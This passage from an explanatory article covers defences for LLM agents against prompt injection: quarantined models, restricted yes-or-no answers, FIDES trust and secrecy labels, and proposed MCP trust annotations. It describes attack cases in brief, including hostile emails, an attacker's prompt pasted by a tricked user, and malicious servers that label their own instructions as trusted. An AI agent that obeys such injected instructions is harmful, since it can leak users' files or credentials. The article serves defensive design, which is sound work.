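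4. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The conversation now contains untrusted data, but only a single yes or no. FIDES can record an answer's type in the answer's label, so the policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse a sentence. A hostile email could still cause a false appointment, but it couldn't make the agent send a file to someone. The AgentDojo evaluation left out the restricted answers, so its scores don't test this idea.

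Restricted answers don't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may legitimately need to follow external documentation. A developer who asks an agent to install a program from its online guide wants it to run the guide's commands, which a yes-or-no answer can't convey. The host could ask the developer to approve each command, or run the agent in a sandbox that contains nothing private. Labels are still useful because they let the host ask for approval only when an action depends on outside text.

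### Who assigns the labels

All these checks depend on the data being labeled correctly at the start. Costa and colleagues infer some labels from the data. For instance, they assume that an email's sender and recipients are allowed to read it, though they concede that someone may have shared it more widely. GitHub's lockdown mode relies on a similar inference when it accepts text only from people with push access.

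The user's own request normally counts as trusted, which is wrong if someone has tricked the user into pasting an attacker's text. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, the trust rule would have let the upload through. A secrecy label on the employee's credentials could still have stopped it.

Missing labels are another danger. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating such data as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would add to label creep.

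The server often has the most information about the data it returns, so it could supply the labels. MCP already has four optional hints about a tool, including whether it only reads data and whether it interacts with the outside world. SEP-1913, a proposal by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server could then mark returned data as private, for example, and a host could refuse to pass that data to a tool that contacts outsiders.

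SEP-1913 was a draft in March. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, still lists it as a draft. The charter also leaves open whether tool results should have annotations at all. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making labels compulsory, including one for whether data is sensitive. This would help with missing labels, since many servers don't provide even the existing hints.

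A compulsory label can still be false. When MCP's designers discussed the original hints, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. A malicious server can mark its own instructions as trusted, and an honest one can make mistakes, as GitHub's did when it checked authors' access with the wrong user's credentials. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) recommends signed tool definitions and audit trails, which would show who made a claim but not whether it is true.

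A host can safely accept a server's label that adds a restriction, such as "untrusted" or "private", because a false one can only reduce usefulness. It needs some other reason to trust a label that removes a restriction. A company that runs both the host and the server may have good reason to trust its own labels, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* suggests certification for outside vendors. For any other server, the user or the host's developer can set one label for everything it returns. For example, Ana could mark all results from a web-fetching server as untrusted, and the server's own labels couldn't override that.
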